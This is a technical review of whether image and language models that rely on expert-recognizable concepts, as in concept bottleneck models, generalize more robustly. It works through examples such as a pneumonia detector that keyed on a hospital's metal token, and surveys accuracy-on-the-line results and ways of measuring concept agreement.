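# Does reliance on human-recognizable concepts predict robust generalization?

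## What does it mean for a model to rely on human concepts and to generalize robustly?

Image classifiers and language models learn from examples, which usually don't specify which properties of an input to use. Some models use properties that a specialist would recognize, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray. Others use properties that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data but that no specialist would accept as a reason for it. Developers can inspect a model before they deploy it, but they cannot collect data from conditions that have not arisen yet, so it would be useful to know whether relying on recognizable properties makes a model perform better on new data.

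### A pneumonia detector and a metal token

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network trained on both could score well either by finding signs of disease in the lungs or by identifying the hospital system and assigning Mount Sinai patients a higher risk. A separate network recognized NIH images 99.95% of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. The researchers measured the pneumonia detector's performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one,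 where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detector reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the test images from the first two systems.

The drop in Indiana does not by itself show that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and all its patients were outpatients. So Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was distributed between Mount Sinai and NIH. As the imbalance grew, the network scored higher on the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. With 5% pneumonia at each training hospital, it scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and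 0.641 in Indiana.

A concept is a property of an input that a person can name and recognize, such as a hazy patch in the lung or the metal token. An expert concept is one that specialists in the task use to justify their own judgments, which includes the hazy patch but not the token. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data like the training data (new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH), and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from it (Indiana).

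Shortcuts go undetected in ordinary testing because it measures in-distribution accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but guesses at random when the shapes move, because it has learned their positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), so testing on similar pictures can't show which one the network learned.

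Machine learning researchers often call a correlation spurious because it fails on new data, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents. If "human concept" just meant "not a shortcut", models that rely on human concepts would generalize by definition. To test whether they do, someone has to fix the list of expert concepts without first checking which cues still work after a shift. A cue that isn't on the list could then turn out to generalize. For example, hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a network could learn that a portable image means a higher risk of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues note that cues like this, which reflect common medical practice, may generalize well and still be of little use to a doctor. A cue that did generalize would not count as a shortcut under the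 definition above, even though no radiologist would accept it as a sign of pneumonia.

### Concept bottleneck models

Most networks map pixels directly to an answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given concept affected the result. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that puts concepts between the input and the answer. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a function g takes an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a score for each named concept. A second function f takes those scores and returns the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect it only through the concept scores.

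Their main example is grading osteoarthritis in the knee. The data contain 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. It uses ten concepts, all graded by hand: bone spurs at four sites in the joint, hardened bone at the same four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. These count as expert concepts because radiologists use them to assign the severity grade. Koh and colleagues left out eight other features that radiologists grade, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training images lacked them and the model could not learn them. For most of the ten concepts, the "true" value is a single radiologist's reading.

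Each training example is a triple of image, concept grades and answer, and Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using it:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the radiologists' concept grades from the image, and f separately learns to predict severity from the radiologists' own grades. The two meet only at test time, when f receives g's scores.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores, mistakes included, and can adapt to them.
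- In joint training, g and f learn together, by minimizing a single quantity: the error on the answer plus λ times the summed error on the concepts.

The weight λ (lambda) controls how much the concepts count in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, whose middle layer isn't trained to match the radiologists' grades. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for the knee task, where the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was between 0.418 and 0.435 of a grade for the three kinds of CBM and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, identifying 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing color, the CBMs did somewhat worse, with error rates of 20 to 24% compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

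A CBM also lets a person overwrite a concept score and see how the answer changes. Replacing two of the model's ten knee scores with the radiologists' grades cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01, the same kind of correction made the predictions slightly worse. The ten scores in the middle layer were still named after clinical findings, but they matched those findings less closely. A score can also carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning, which researchers call leakage.

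### Four meanings of "the model uses this concept"

A report that a model "uses" bone spurs may mean that the model encodes the concept, relies on it, detects it correctly, or bases its predictions on the reasons an expert would give. One of these can be true without the others.

A model encodes a concept if the information is present in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict the concept. Concept reliance is the degree to which changing the concept inside the model changes the output, so testing for it requires an intervention. In a CBM, researchers intervene by editing one concept's score. This measures the concept's effect on the model's output, which can differ from its effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example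 of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. A model could rely heavily on swelling even if inducing swelling in a real knee would not change the arthritis.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the information a probe can read from a model may differ greatly from the information the model relies on. They trained a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes. They then copied the activations for single patches from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch more than 90% of the time, yet copying that patch had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying the patch changed the answer. The experiment used one small model and artificial images,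 but it shows that a probe can err in both directions. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a property must be extractable from a model before the model can use it. That rule holds for information in any form, but a linear probe finds only some forms, so it can miss a property the model uses.

A similar gap appears in a large language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that reads "true" or "false" from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and splits it into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%.

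Finding that a medical model encodes a concept is not enough to show that it relies on that concept. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found that networks they had trained only to detect fluid around the lung also encoded the patient's age. A probe could estimate age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for guessing the mean age. The researchers then trained 125 versions of the network that encoded age to different degrees. Versions that encoded more age information treated age groups slightly less equally, and the effect was much larger when age was made a better clue to the diagnosis in the training data. A skin model also encoded age strongly, and acne is closely associated with age, but strengthening or weakening the encoding produced no systematic change in fairness, so a probe alone would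 have suggested a shortcut for which the intervention found no evidence.

Researchers normally check whether a model detects concepts correctly by comparing its concept scores with expert labels on held-out images. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can pass this check if the images are skewed. Suppose one scanner imaged all the knees with bone spurs and no others. A model could then score "bone spur" perfectly by recognizing the scanner, but it would miss bone spurs in images from other scanners.

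Whether an expert would use a concept depends on the experts. A network can encode the metal token, detect it almost without error and rely on it heavily, even though no radiologist would accept a diagnosis based on it. Concept agreement, the quantity whose predictive value is in question, is how closely the concepts that a model detects and uses match those that an expert would detect and use. A probe result alone measures only part of this agreement.

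### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation in which a target, usually a model's accuracy, stays within a stated tolerance when something else changes in a stated way. A claim that a model is robust therefore has to specify both the change and the tolerance, such as a new brand of scanner and a loss of at most two points of accuracy. Four kinds of change recur in the research on concepts, and they test different things.

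Corrupted images are the mildest kind of shift for this purpose. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 19 artificial distortions, including fog, brightness changes and random noise, to a standard set of small photographs. The objects and their surroundings stay the same, so the benchmark tests tolerance to poor image quality. It does little to expose shortcuts, because a metal token would still be recognizable in light fog and would still go with the same hospital.

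Changing the background of an image tests whether a model relies on one known shortcut. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. A model that had learned to identify species by background fails this test, and the experimenters can attribute the failure to the background because they changed nothing else.

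A test at another hospital is more realistic but lacks that control. In Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue slides from breast cancer patients, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Staining and imaging differ between hospitals, and nobody has fully listed the differences. This kind of shift will occur when a medical model is used in practice, but a drop in accuracy does not show which cue caused it.

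The harshest test is the reversed-confounder test. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws all the positive training cases from one group and all the negative cases from another, then swaps the groups for the test. For example, if every sick patient in training is male and every healthy one female, every sick patient in the test is female and every healthy one male. A model that has learned only the patient's sex gets every test case wrong, which is worse than chance. The paper uses ten such tests, five for chest X-rays (sex, age, race, body position and source dataset) and five for skin lesions (sex, age, site on the body, skin color and hospital). These tests are very sensitive to reliance on the chosen cue, but they are artificial, since complete reversals rarely occur in clinics. A model that does well on them may also still rely on a cue that nobody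 thought to reverse.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"Models that reason like experts generalize better" can be a claim about correlation, about cause or about prediction.

If the claim is about correlation, it means that models with higher concept agreement tend to be more robust. Testing this requires many models, with agreement measured before the shift and accuracy measured after it. A correlation would not explain why the two go together. For example, more varied training data might make a network better at both detecting lung findings and coping with a new scanner, without either ability causing the other.

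If agreement causes robustness, then raising a model's agreement while changing nothing else should make it more robust. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the data and architecture the same and varies only the agreement, for instance through λ. A CBM differs from an ordinary network in its narrow middle layer and extra labels as well as its expert concepts, so a fair comparison also needs a control model with a bottleneck whose concepts no expert chose. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

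Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know whether concept agreement predicts robustness better than ordinary test accuracy does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line after both axes were rescaled. Accuracy on familiar data accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. On shifts like these, concept agreement can add almost nothing to the prediction.

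On Camelyon17, by contrast, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares rival algorithms for predicting a model's performance on shifted data, and finds that they fail when a spurious correlation defines the subgroups in the data. So a useful test of concept agreement would be to take models with equal in-distribution accuracy, rank them by agreement before anyone has seen the new hospital's data, and check whether the ranking matches their accuracy there. Agreement could pass this test without causing robustness. It could also cause some robustness and still fail, if in-distribution accuracy already reflected the benefit.

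## Why might agreement with experts predict reliability?

Several models can fit the same training data equally well while using different cues, as in the example of the stars and moons. Experts' cues usually depend on the disease or object itself, so they should keep working when the hospital or the camera changes. If so, a model that uses them should lose less accuracy than an equally accurate model that uses other cues, and measuring concept agreement before deployment would help developers choose between the two.

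### Equally accurate models can behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same in-distribution accuracy. To see how much such models differ outside that distribution, they repeated training runs and changed only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights.

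Researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUC scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new images (287 compared with 3,712) probably doesn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions had similar test scores, from 0.87 to 0.90, but differed in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

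The BERT result shows that models with similar test scores can rely on a particular shortcut to very different degrees. The retina result shows only that the copies differed, because D'Amour and colleagues did not check which visual signs each copy used.

They distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy, so the most accurate model on that data has to use it. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so a model that ignores the ink is less accurate on the test set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports the same effect in simpler models, where learning a spurious correlation can lower the error on in-distribution data. A developer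 could choose the more expert-like model without losing test accuracy in cases of underspecification, but in cases of structural failure that model looks worse until the data change.

### Why experts' cues should persist

Fluid in the lung absorbs more X-rays than air does, so it shows up as a pale area in any hospital. The metal token predicted pneumonia only because one hospital system had sicker patients than the other. Because that relationship depends on which hospitals are in the dataset, it is much more likely to fail at a new hospital than one that depends on physics and anatomy. Radiologists have also used their signs across many hospitals and several generations of scanner, and they would probably have stopped using a sign that often failed.

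A recognizable cue isn't necessarily stable. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset for detecting collapsed lungs in which many of the positive images showed a chest tube. Any doctor can name a chest tube, and it is connected to the disease, but doctors insert it after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The stability argument therefore applies to expert concepts, not to everything a person can name.

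Even if a concept is stable, the probability of disease it implies can still change between hospitals. Suppose a finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half the patients are sick, a patient with the finding has an 80% chance of being sick. At a second hospital where 5% are sick, the chance is about 17%. A model that uses the finding would rank patients equally well at both hospitals, but the probabilities it learned at the first would be far too high at the second.

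### A bound with a term for shortcuts

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. By "misaligned features" they mean features that people consider irrelevant to the task, which has nothing to do with AI alignment. They assume that there are two rules for labeling an image. The expert rule gives the right answer everywhere. The shortcut rule uses other features and gives the same answers as the expert rule on the training distribution, but not in general. For a model θ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

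error on new data ≤ error on training data + c(θ) + φ.

- The error on training data is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong.
- The term c(θ) is the share of training examples that the model gets right but would get wrong if someone changed only the features the shortcut rule uses. For a model that relies on the metal token, these are the X-rays where moving or deleting the token could change a correct answer.
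- The term φ allows for luck in the choice of training examples. It shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and it grows with the number of models that training could have returned. In the simplest version it equals √((ln|Θ| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where |Θ| is that number of models.

With a million possible models, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.03. If a model has 2% training error and its correct answers depend on the shortcut in 60% of cases (c(θ) = 0.60), its error bound is 0.02 + 0.60 + 0.03, or 65%. A second model with 4% training error and a c(θ) of 0.05 has a bound of 12%. The second model has the better guarantee even though its training error is higher.

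These numbers are only illustrative. A network with a million 32-bit weights has so many possible settings that φ is about 33 in this version, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on error, so a model with a high c(θ) may still do well if the shortcut also holds at the new hospital.

The theorem is about reliance on the shortcut, which is not the same as agreement with experts. Wang and colleagues connect them by assuming that a model must have learned at least one of the two rules for any example it gets right. If it gets an example right without using the shortcut, it must then be using the expert rule. They accept that real data probably contain several shortcuts, in which case a model could avoid the known one and use another. Computing c(θ) also requires someone to say which features are misaligned. Wang and colleagues consider this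 unavoidable, because the training data's statistics don't show which of two equally successful rules people would endorse.

### Two cues at a new hospital

The theorem assumes that experts are always right and that the shortcut is perfect in training. Neither assumption holds in the following invented example. Suppose half the patients are sick at both a training hospital and a new one. An expert finding gives the right answer for 80% of patients at both hospitals, while a scanner mark gives the right answer for 95% at the training hospital and 5% at the new one. A model that uses only the mark is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the finding at the training hospital (95% versus 80%), but much less accurate at the new one (5% versus 80%).

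At the training hospital, a model that used both cues would be no more accurate than one that used only the mark. If the two cues err independently, the mark multiplies the odds of disease by 19 (95/5) and the finding multiplies them by 4 (80/20), so the best guess follows the mark whenever the cues conflict. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model toward ignoring the finding.

Real models may use both the finding and the mark. If a model follows the finding for a share *a* of patients and the mark for the rest, its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.15*a* at the training hospital and 0.05 + 0.75*a* at the new one. Following the finding for another 10% of patients lowers accuracy by 1.5 points at the training hospital and raises it by 7.5 points at the new one. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, with shape as the stable cue and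 color as the shortcut. When color matched the answer 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test, an ordinary learner scored close to 99% in training and 14% in the test. A predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on both. A learner that used only color would have scored 2% in the test, so the ordinary learner probably still used shape to some extent.

The advantage of the expert finding depends on what changes at the new hospital:

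| At the new hospital | Accuracy using the finding | Accuracy using the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The mark goes with the opposite answer | 80% | 5% |
| The mark is missing, so the model guesses | 80% | 50% |
| The mark stays valid | 80% | 95% |
| The mark goes with the opposite answer, and the finding detector fails on the new scanner | 50% | 5% |

The model with lower concept agreement is more accurate at both hospitals if the mark stays valid. If the detector fails, the model can no longer identify the finding, even though it still accompanies the disease. The model's concept agreement looked perfect at the training hospital, so it did not reveal this risk.

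More generally, let *s* be the share of patients for whom the finding gives the right answer at the new hospital, *q* the share for whom the model reads the finding correctly, and *m* the share for whom the mark gives the right answer. If the model's reading errors are independent of the finding's own errors, the expert-like model's accuracy is *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). The second term covers patients for whom the two errors cancel. Higher agreement goes with higher accuracy only when this total exceeds *m*. For that to happen when *s* is 0.8, the mark must be right for less than 80% of patients if the model always reads the finding correctly, and for less than 62% if the model reads it correctly for 70% of patients.

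"Reliable" can also mean either that a model's accuracy drops little under new conditions or that its accuracy there is high. If the mark's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the model using the mark would lose ten points and the expert-like model would lose none, but the model using the mark would still be more accurate. Concept agreement would then predict a smaller drop but a lower score.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

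Experts' cues might also be incomplete, because some useful features may be invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues made the best-known case for such features in 2019. Wang and colleagues cite that work for the idea that images contain imperceptible features that correlate with the right answer and partly explain adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. On this view, the network is responding to features that predict the label on ordinary new images, not to meaningless noise, but a tiny deliberate change can reverse those features.

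This weakens the inference that a feature will fail because no expert would use it. Suppose a texture invisible to people gives the right answer for 90% of patients at every hospital. A model that uses it would share no concepts with experts but would outperform the finding they rely on at every hospital, unless someone tampered with the images. Wang and colleagues accept that models need not always see as people do, and give scientific discovery at the molecular scale as a case where seeing differently might help.

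Features that people can't see can also be shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not yet been able to perceive. If race is associated with a diagnosis at one hospital but not at another, a model that relies on these features could be less accurate at the second hospital. Low concept agreement therefore doesn't show whether an invisible feature is useful or harmful, only that the stability argument gives no reason to trust the model.

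### Accuracy on the line

Test accuracy is a strong alternative to concept agreement because developers measure it anyway and it often predicts out-of-distribution accuracy very well. Miller and colleagues found that the two accuracies fall along straight lines when both are plotted after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%.

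The lines usually lie below the diagonal, so models do worse on the new data by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and almost never off it. Miller and colleagues tested neural networks and much simpler classifiers on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that they fell on the same line. If differences in concept reliance had a large effect on robustness under such shifts, some of these models should have landed well above or below the line.

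The pattern has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, in-distribution accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, it explained 93%. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, accuracy at the new hospital varied widely between models, even after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images, known as strong data augmentation, reduced this spread but did not remove it. Shortcuts might explain part of the spread, but Miller and colleagues also suspect that many images from the same slide or hospital are so similar that the test set is effectively smaller than its number of images suggests.

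Their theory suggests why a shortcut might break the pattern. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, they prove that accuracies fall close to a line if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. A reversed-confounder test resembles the adversarial case, because the experimenter changes the cue that the models have probably learned.

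Other work finds similar failures. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when the data contain a spurious correlation. According to *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on new data.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a perfect line can only help a developer choose between models. It doesn't give a model's accuracy at a new hospital unless someone has labeled data from there. The paper instead uses agreement between pairs of models, which needs no labels and is separate from agreement with experts. When accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree fall on a line with the same slope and position, so unlabeled images from the new hospital are enough to estimate accuracy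 there. *Accuracy on the Curve* finds that with a spurious correlation the agreement rates lie above the accuracies, which would make the estimate too optimistic. The failures that *ODP-Bench* found also disappeared when its experimenters reran five prediction algorithms on subgroups without a strong spurious correlation.

### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight lines appear because most benchmarks don't change the shortcuts enough to expose them, not because harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. They derive the conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most leading benchmarks still show the line. *On Domain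 Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a related condition, that the shortcut's relationship with the answer has to reverse or become much weaker on the new data.

Suppose, for example, that the scanner mark is right 90% of the time at the new hospital instead of 5%. A model that follows the finding for a share *a* of patients then scores 0.95 − 0.15*a* at the training hospital and 0.90 − 0.10*a* at the new one. Models that rely more on the mark do better at both hospitals, so plotting their accuracies gives a rising line. That line would look reassuring even though almost every model used the shortcut, and it would slope downward at any hospital where the mark was right less than 80% of the time.

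An average over a whole benchmark can also hide a group of cases where the relationship reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then used some of the models to search for images on which the relationship reversed and others to check the result. On a selected set of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60. It stayed strongly positive on random selections and was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

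The researchers chose the images to make the correlation as low as possible, so the −0.60 isn't an estimate of what a hospital should expect. The set is still strikingly large, and the check on separate models makes a fluke unlikely. The selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race, some conditions of the lung lining and the presence of medical devices, which is consistent with shortcuts but doesn't identify one. The effect also varied between benchmarks. On PACS, which tests whether models can recognize objects in sketches, the largest set with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

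According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend that people who study generalization prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, where in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. That makes sense for finding shortcuts, but it would bias a comparison between predictors, because almost any other measure could look good on those benchmarks. A fair test of concept agreement would include benchmarks with and without accuracy on the line.

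### What concept agreement has to add

If better models are better at everything, including detecting bone spurs, concept agreement will correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy but add nothing to what in-distribution accuracy already predicts. A partial correlation checks for this. The researcher uses each model's in-distribution accuracy to predict its out-of-distribution accuracy and its concept agreement, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and correlates the two sets of differences. A positive correlation means that, among models with equal in-distribution accuracy, those with higher concept agreement tend to be more accurate out of distribution.

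The same number comes from the three ordinary correlations between agreement (A), in-distribution accuracy (I) and accuracy on new data (N):

partial correlation = (r_AN − r_AI × r_NI) / √((1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_NI²)).

Suppose agreement with experts correlates at 0.6 with accuracy on new data. If in-distribution accuracy correlates at 0.9 with accuracy on new data and at 0.65 with agreement, then agreement adds almost nothing, because its partial correlation with accuracy on new data, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is about 0.05. If in-distribution accuracy instead correlates at 0.2 with both, the partial correlation is about 0.58. The first case resembles a benchmark with "accuracy on the line", where in-distribution accuracy closely predicts accuracy on new data, and the second resembles a shift where it predicts poorly.

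*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) compares 491 vision models and finds that those with greater resemblance to human perception are more robust to distribution shift, even after controlling for ordinary accuracy. This shows that resemblance to the general public's perception can help predict robustness beyond what accuracy predicts, but it doesn't settle whether agreement with experts' concepts can too.

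The scanner mark example shows when agreement with experts could add information beyond test accuracy. If the mark is right 80% of the time at the training hospital, every mixture of the two cues scores 80% there, while accuracy at the new hospital ranges from 5% to 80%. Test accuracy can't separate these models, a problem called underspecification, but their reliance on the finding separates them perfectly. If the mark is right 95% of the time in training, test accuracy and reliance on the finding can each be calculated from the other, so agreement adds nothing to a regression fitted after the new hospital's results are in. But before deployment, a developer doesn't know whether higher test accuracy will go with better or worse results at the new hospital, and would choose the wrong model by assuming better.

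A partial correlation computed on one set of results isn't enough. Researchers would need to state the direction of the expected effect in advance and use a large in-distribution test set. If test accuracy is a noisy measure of a model's true in-distribution accuracy, controlling for it removes only part of the effect of general quality, and researchers can mistake the rest for an effect of concept agreement.

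## How is agreement measured, and do named concepts carry their named meaning?

To test whether concept agreement predicts robustness, researchers must score each model's agreement, and they have at least six ways to do so. Some scores capture which concepts a model encodes and others capture which concepts it relies on, so a model can look expert-like on one score and not on another.

| Measure | What it compares | Encoding or reliance? |
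|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | The model's concept scores with expert labels | Encoding |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations with expert labels | Encoding |
| Concept activation vectors | The answer before and after a small push toward the concept | Reliance |
| Mask overlap | An attribution map with the region an expert outlined | Reliance, as the attribution method estimates it |
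| Weight signs | The weights on concept scores with the signs experts expect | Reliance |
| Abstraction alignment | The model's confusions with a human hierarchy | Neither directly |

### How the measures work

Concept accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts. If 5% of knees have a cyst, a detector that always predicts "no cyst" is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it, so that detector scores only 50%.

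The concept labels can also fail to match the photograph. CUB, the set of 11,788 bird photographs used in the species task described earlier, has become the standard test for CBMs. Koh and colleagues reduced labeling errors by taking a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if it shows only the bird's head. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found a match for about 82% of image–concept pairs. A detector that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82% against these labels, so a model that scores 95% probably infers many concepts from the species. The 82% is rough because a single online worker annotated each photograph, but it rises only to 84% when the researchers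 count just the annotations the workers were sure of.

A linear probe applies the same check to an ordinary network, so it depends on the same labels.

Concept activation vectors test reliance, which a probe cannot do. Kim and colleagues introduced the method, called TCAV, in 2018. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with some random images, and records the network's activations for both sets at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction in which it points toward the striped images is the concept activation vector, v. If a(x) is the activations for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns those activations into a score for the class "zebra", the sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

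S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly toward "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) for one image. Then S(x) is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so this image counts toward the score. An image with a sensitivity of 0.001 would count just as much, so a score near 1 doesn't show that the concept has a large effect. The vector may also represent something other than the concept. If most of the example images of bone spurs came from one scanner, v would partly represent that scanner.

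Mask overlap compares an attribution map with a region that an expert has outlined. The researcher keeps the map's highest-valued pixels and computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. Suppose a radiologist outlines 200 pixels, the researcher keeps the map's top 300, and 100 pixels are in both. The IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. If the researcher keeps only the top 120 pixels and 90 of them are inside the outline, the IoU rises to 90/230, or 0.39, although the model hasn't changed. Overlap also measures only location, so a network could score well by responding to a scanner artifact in the right part of the lung.

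The attribution method can also be at fault. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made attribution maps for the concept scores of CBMs that classify birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. The models may have used the wrong evidence, but the researchers also suspect that existing attribution methods don't suit CBMs.

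In a CBM whose second half is linear, the score for an answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so an expert can check whether each weight has the expected sign. For instance, a bone spur should raise the predicted severity of arthritis. Signs can be unreliable when concepts occur together. If spurs at two sites are always both present or both absent, weights of +1 and +1 give the same predictions as weights of +3 and −1, but the second set has a "wrong" sign. Experts also need to say what the absence of a concept implies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a bird model in which the strongest evidence that one bird was a rose-breasted grosbeak was that its belly and breast did not have a solid pattern.

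*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) measures how well a model's confusions, rather than its internal workings, align with human categories. It starts from a hierarchy that people have already agreed on, such as one that groups oaks and maples under "trees". It adds up the model's probabilities within each group and measures how much of the model's uncertainty, calculated as entropy (H = −Σ p ln p), disappears at the higher level. If a model gives 60%, 20% and 20% to three kinds of tree, its entropy falls from 0.95 at the species level to 0 at the group level. If it divides its probability in the same way between three unrelated groups, the entropy stays at 0.95.

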